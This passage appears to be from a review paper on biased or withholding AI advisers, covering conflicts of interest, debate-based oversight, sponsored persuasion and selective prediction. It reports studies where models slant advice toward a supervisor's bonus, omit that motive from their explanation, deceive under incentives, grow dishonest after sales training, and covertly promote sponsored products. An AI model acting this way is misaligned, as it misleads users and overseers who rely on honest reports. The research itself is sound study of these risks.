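An assistant's place in an organisation can also bias its advice. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut its spending on research or marketing. A cut would raise this year's profit at the expense of later years, and the chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if profit reached a target. The forecast already met the target in half of the trials and fell $30,000 short in the rest.

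When the forecast fell short, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1% of the budget, and models that reported to an outside auditor raised it by 4.3%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). In a follow-up, four models all reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to a colleague. The shortfall raised the recommended cut by 12.2% of the budget when the bonus was his and by 4.2% when it was the colleague's (p = 0.008).

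The models in this study often discussed the bonus openly, so the problem was usually biased advice rather than withheld information. But So and Imas print one example of both. In its reasoning, the model calculated that the cut would secure the bonus, then added that the bonus shouldn't be the main reason for the cut. Its explanation to the chief executive recommended the cut but included neither point. So and Imas caution that this one example doesn't establish why the two texts differ.

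*DecepEval* (2026) tested the effect of incentives more broadly, with 1,532 cases from 28 professional settings. Each case has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict. These additions made deception more common across the nine models tested, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions.

AI assistants can leave things out even when they have no incentive to. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies models given two contradictory documents. A model may answer from one without mentioning the other, so the user doesn't learn that the evidence conflicts. An overseer who took every omission as a sign of bias would misjudge such a model.

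### How language models play games of advice

Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that a biased adviser who is free to lie will report only rough intervals. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers of this kind. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, learned that it would do best if the decision-maker chose a slightly higher number, and sent a message. A statistical procedure then acted as the decision-maker and estimated the original number from the message.

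The models reported almost exactly the state plus their bias, not an interval. With a bias of 0.01, for example, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Anyone who knows the bias can subtract it, so the messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff barely changed its reports.

The table compares the decision-maker's expected loss in the best equilibrium with her loss when the adviser reports the state plus its bias. The last column is an estimate based on the losses that Hasani Balyani and colleagues report for the advisers.

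| Bias | Best equilibrium | She takes the number at face value | She corrects for the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 0.08 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

A decision-maker would want an adviser like this to know the exact state. The theoretical case for a less informed adviser depends on the informed one exploiting what it knows, which these models didn't do.

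AI assistants may not always be so open. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, models trained to reason step by step stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models could therefore play the strategic game, but they didn't do so unprompted.

Training can also change how honest a model is. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain with each other over cheap goods such as rice and soap. After further training to earn as much as possible, the models got better deals but were more dishonest. A developer that trains an assistant to sell can't assume it will stay as open as the models in the previous experiment.

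Before this training, five models took part in a version where one side knew the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay, while the other side knew only its own limit and the range its counterpart's limit could fall in. Another model rated the informed side's honesty on a scale where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true and 2 is withholding without lying. The average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, so the informed side tended to mislead, but it gained nothing by doing so. The uninformed side got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, compared with roughly half when both sides knew everything.

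A rational bargainer should do at least as well with the extra knowledge here. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed models instead made concessions towards the ambitious offers of opponents who lacked that knowledge. The bargaining was between two models, so the result can't show how a person would do against an informed model.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly found that agents withheld information more often than they lied. Buyers in simulated supply-chain negotiations privately knew what type of buyer they were. On average, they revealed their type truthfully about half the time and misrepresented it 1.4% to 4% of the time, depending on the type.

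Models can also be bad at keeping secrets they are supposed to keep. In the party game Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. They talk about the word to find the player who doesn't know it, but they lose if that player guesses it. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), GPT-5 players who knew the word won none of their four-player games against a GPT-5 opponent. They could have won 23% of the games by ignoring the word. In *SocialGym* (2026), players who knew the word said it outright in 68% of games for GPT-5-mini and 96% for GPT-4o.

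Knowing the word hurt these players because they couldn't avoid using it. Their failures suggest that some assistants would reveal facts that a strategic adviser would hide, at least when hiding them requires some subtlety, which leaving out a sponsor's name does not.

The effect of more information also varies by model. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that when models trading with each other had full information, GPT-6 Sol gained less from its trades, while GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained more.

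### Does a more knowledgeable assistant make people more accurate?

Giving an assistant access to more facts can improve its advice. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked models to recommend financial advisory firms in the United States, which must report any criminal convictions, regulatory penalties and similar matters to the regulator. When two open-weight models answered from memory, 39.4% of the firms they named had such a record, compared with 5.1% of all registered firms. This is partly because the models tended to name large firms, which have had more opportunities for misconduct, but size alone would give a rate of only 14.8%.

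A commercial model without web search also named firms with records too often, at a rate of 18.3% overall. With search, the rate was no higher than the market average for any of the five wordings of the question, and significantly lower for three of them. The models had no reason to favour bad firms, so this comparison shows how knowledge helps an assistant without a conflict of interest. It also measures the recommendations, not what people did with them.

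Experiments on *debate* and *consultancy* come closest to testing a knowledgeable but biased adviser on people. In consultancy, a single model that can see the evidence argues for one answer to a question, and a judge who can't see the evidence decides whether to believe the model. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Researchers usually assign the consultant's answer at random, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

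Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about a story that only the models could read. People were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between models, compared with 60% with no help. The models could choose which passages to quote, but they couldn't pass off invented quotations as genuine because the software marked the real ones as verified. Their arguments could still be false. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. People then became more accurate, probably because the true answer was easier to defend against an opponent that could also quote the text.

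Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to more kinds of questions, but used weaker language models as judges instead of people. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed otherwise. Judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

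Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that people judged disputed factual claims up to 10% more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from a single model. This agrees with the theoretical result that a second, opposed adviser can expose what the first one hides.

These experiments vary how well the adviser argues and whether it has an opponent, but they don't compare a consultant that has read the whole text with one that has read half of it. They also assign the consultant's side at random, which differs from a real conflict of interest. A customer who knows that a salesman always leans the same way can allow for it, but the judge in a consultancy experiment has no such clue.

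An assistant that knows more may persuade people without making their judgments more accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The experiment measured how far people's political opinions moved, and most of those opinions have no right answer, so it can't show whether people decided better or worse. It does show that the number of factual claims in an argument isn't a reliable sign of their quality.

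In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied an actual choice by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue. Participants used either an ordinary search page or one of five chatbots. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. Participants could keep the book they picked or take a dollar instead.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
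|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

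About 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance. When the chatbot promoted those books, 61% did, so it must have persuaded about half of the people who would otherwise have picked something else. With the labels, it still persuaded about 44% of them, and the difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions could be due to chance. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so a label was no reason to think a book was better or worse than the others. But people could tell from the label that the chatbot had a motive to praise the book, and they made little allowance for that.

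The chatbot that concealed its purpose sold fewer sponsored books than the one that promoted them freely, presumably because it had to be more restrained. But its bias was also much harder to detect, and only 14.6% of people noticed any.

It is less clear that people chose badly. Between 30% and 39% kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant difference between the groups. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, most people who had kept a book stood by it. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot promoted sponsored books, compared with 1 point in the search group. The sponsored books cost readers nothing extra, whereas the sponsored flights in the study by Wu and colleagues cost nearly twice as much.

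### What people do when a system holds something back

In the studies of advertising, people didn't know that the assistant was leaving something out. By contrast, systems that use *selective prediction* withhold an answer when it is uncertain or likely to mislead, and notify the user that they have done so. Designers usually test these systems by simulation, assuming that a person who gets no answer will decide just as she would have without the system.

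Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each clinician read nine real cases of patients with severe breathing trouble and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians had no help with the first three cases. For the other six, a system rated how likely each disease was. One group saw every rating. For the other group, the system hid its wrong ratings, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

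The table covers only the decisions where the system's rating was one of those selected for hiding.

| | No system | Rating shown | Rating hidden, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong ratings misled the clinicians. Hiding those ratings removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong ratings. They seem to have taken a missing rating as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases with visible ratings may have come to mind more easily.

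Like the clinicians, the players in Jin and colleagues' experiment found silence more reassuring than they should have, and they guessed too high when an adviser stayed silent. The clinicians' error is more surprising, because the system had no motive to hide anything and openly indicated that it was holding back.

Experience with such systems may help. When the system deferred, clinicians who had never used one missed needed treatments 13 percentage points more often than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points for those who had. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

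These figures leave out the ratings that the system got right and showed, so we can't tell from them whether clinicians would do better overall with the system than without it. The study also doesn't test strategic withholding, because the system hid ratings based on whether they were wrong, not on which treatment they favoured. The results are still relevant to strategic advisers, because if doctors take silence as a sign of health, a system built to hold down an insurer's costs could reduce treatment just by deferring more often.

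A system may also hold back correct information because people would use it badly. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, developed a method for deciding when to show someone a model's prediction. For each case, it estimates

value of showing = chance of a mistake without the prediction − chance of a mistake with it

and shows the prediction only if this value is positive. If there is a limit on how often it can show one, it picks the cases with the highest values. A simpler rule would show the prediction whenever a case looks hard, but help isn't always useful on hard cases.

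Giacchetta and colleagues tried the method on existing records of people sorting emails into genuine and fraudulent ones, and identifying objects in blurred photographs.

| | Never shown | Always shown | Shown selectively, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81% |
| Photographs | 77% | 85% | 86% |

By Blackwell's theorem, extra information can't hurt someone who reasons perfectly and decides alone. But people who saw the model's prediction did worse on the emails than people who didn't, so a system designed to help people might do so by withholding its prediction.

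The gain from giving advice selectively is small. The email test used 200 emails, so the increase from 79% to 81% is about four emails, and 81% is the best result from nine limits on how often the system could give advice. The calculation also combines answers from people who had help with answers from people who had none. It assumes that people who know the system has withheld advice will decide like people who never had a system, which wasn't true of the clinicians.

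Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 new participants, comparing a group for whom the method controlled when predictions appeared with a group that could request them. Neither study had a group that always saw predictions or one that never did. On the photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the method controlled the predictions and 77% when they could request them. On the emails, there was no significant difference (82% and 83%).

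People's reluctance to follow advice they didn't ask for may explain the result on the emails. Participants who asked for a prediction followed it 96% of the time, while those who got one without asking followed it 85% of the time. If the second group had always followed it, they would have been right on 85% of the emails instead of 82%. Giving an assistant information about when its advice would help may therefore improve people's decisions less than the benchmark suggests.

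### Combining the two questions in one experiment

The table sorts the main studies by what they varied and by why the system might hold something back or slant its advice.

| Study | What it varied | Reason to withhold or slant | Did people decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | User's wealth, instructions | Company's commission | No |
| So and Imas | Reporting line, who gets the bonus | Supervisor's gain | No |
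| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | Size of the adviser's bias | Adviser's own payoff | No |
| *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* | Access to search | None | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Orders to promote, label or conceal | Sponsor's gain | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Whether likely errors appear | Avoiding errors | Yes |
| Giacchetta and colleagues | Who chooses when help appears | Avoiding unhelpful advice | Yes |

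Only Salvi and colleagues tested strategic withholding on people, and their chatbot withheld its motive, not what it knew about the books. None of these studies varied both the assistant's knowledge and its freedom to withhold.

A simple experiment could use the A/B/C example. Some participants would get advice from an assistant that knows only whether the state is A, and others from one that knows the exact state. Within each of these two groups, half of the assistants would have to report everything they knew, and half could say anything, which makes four groups in all. In the best equilibrium for the decision-maker, extra knowledge would hurt her only when the assistant could say anything. She would earn 0.1 on average with an assistant that knew the exact state and could say anything, and 0.4 in each of the other three groups.

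If the assistants were as open as those in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment, the value would be close to 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the harm would disappear. The harm might return if they had first been trained to make a profit, as the bargaining models were.

Such an experiment wouldn't need to be large. If people and assistants behaved as the theory predicts, about 125 independent decisions in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.
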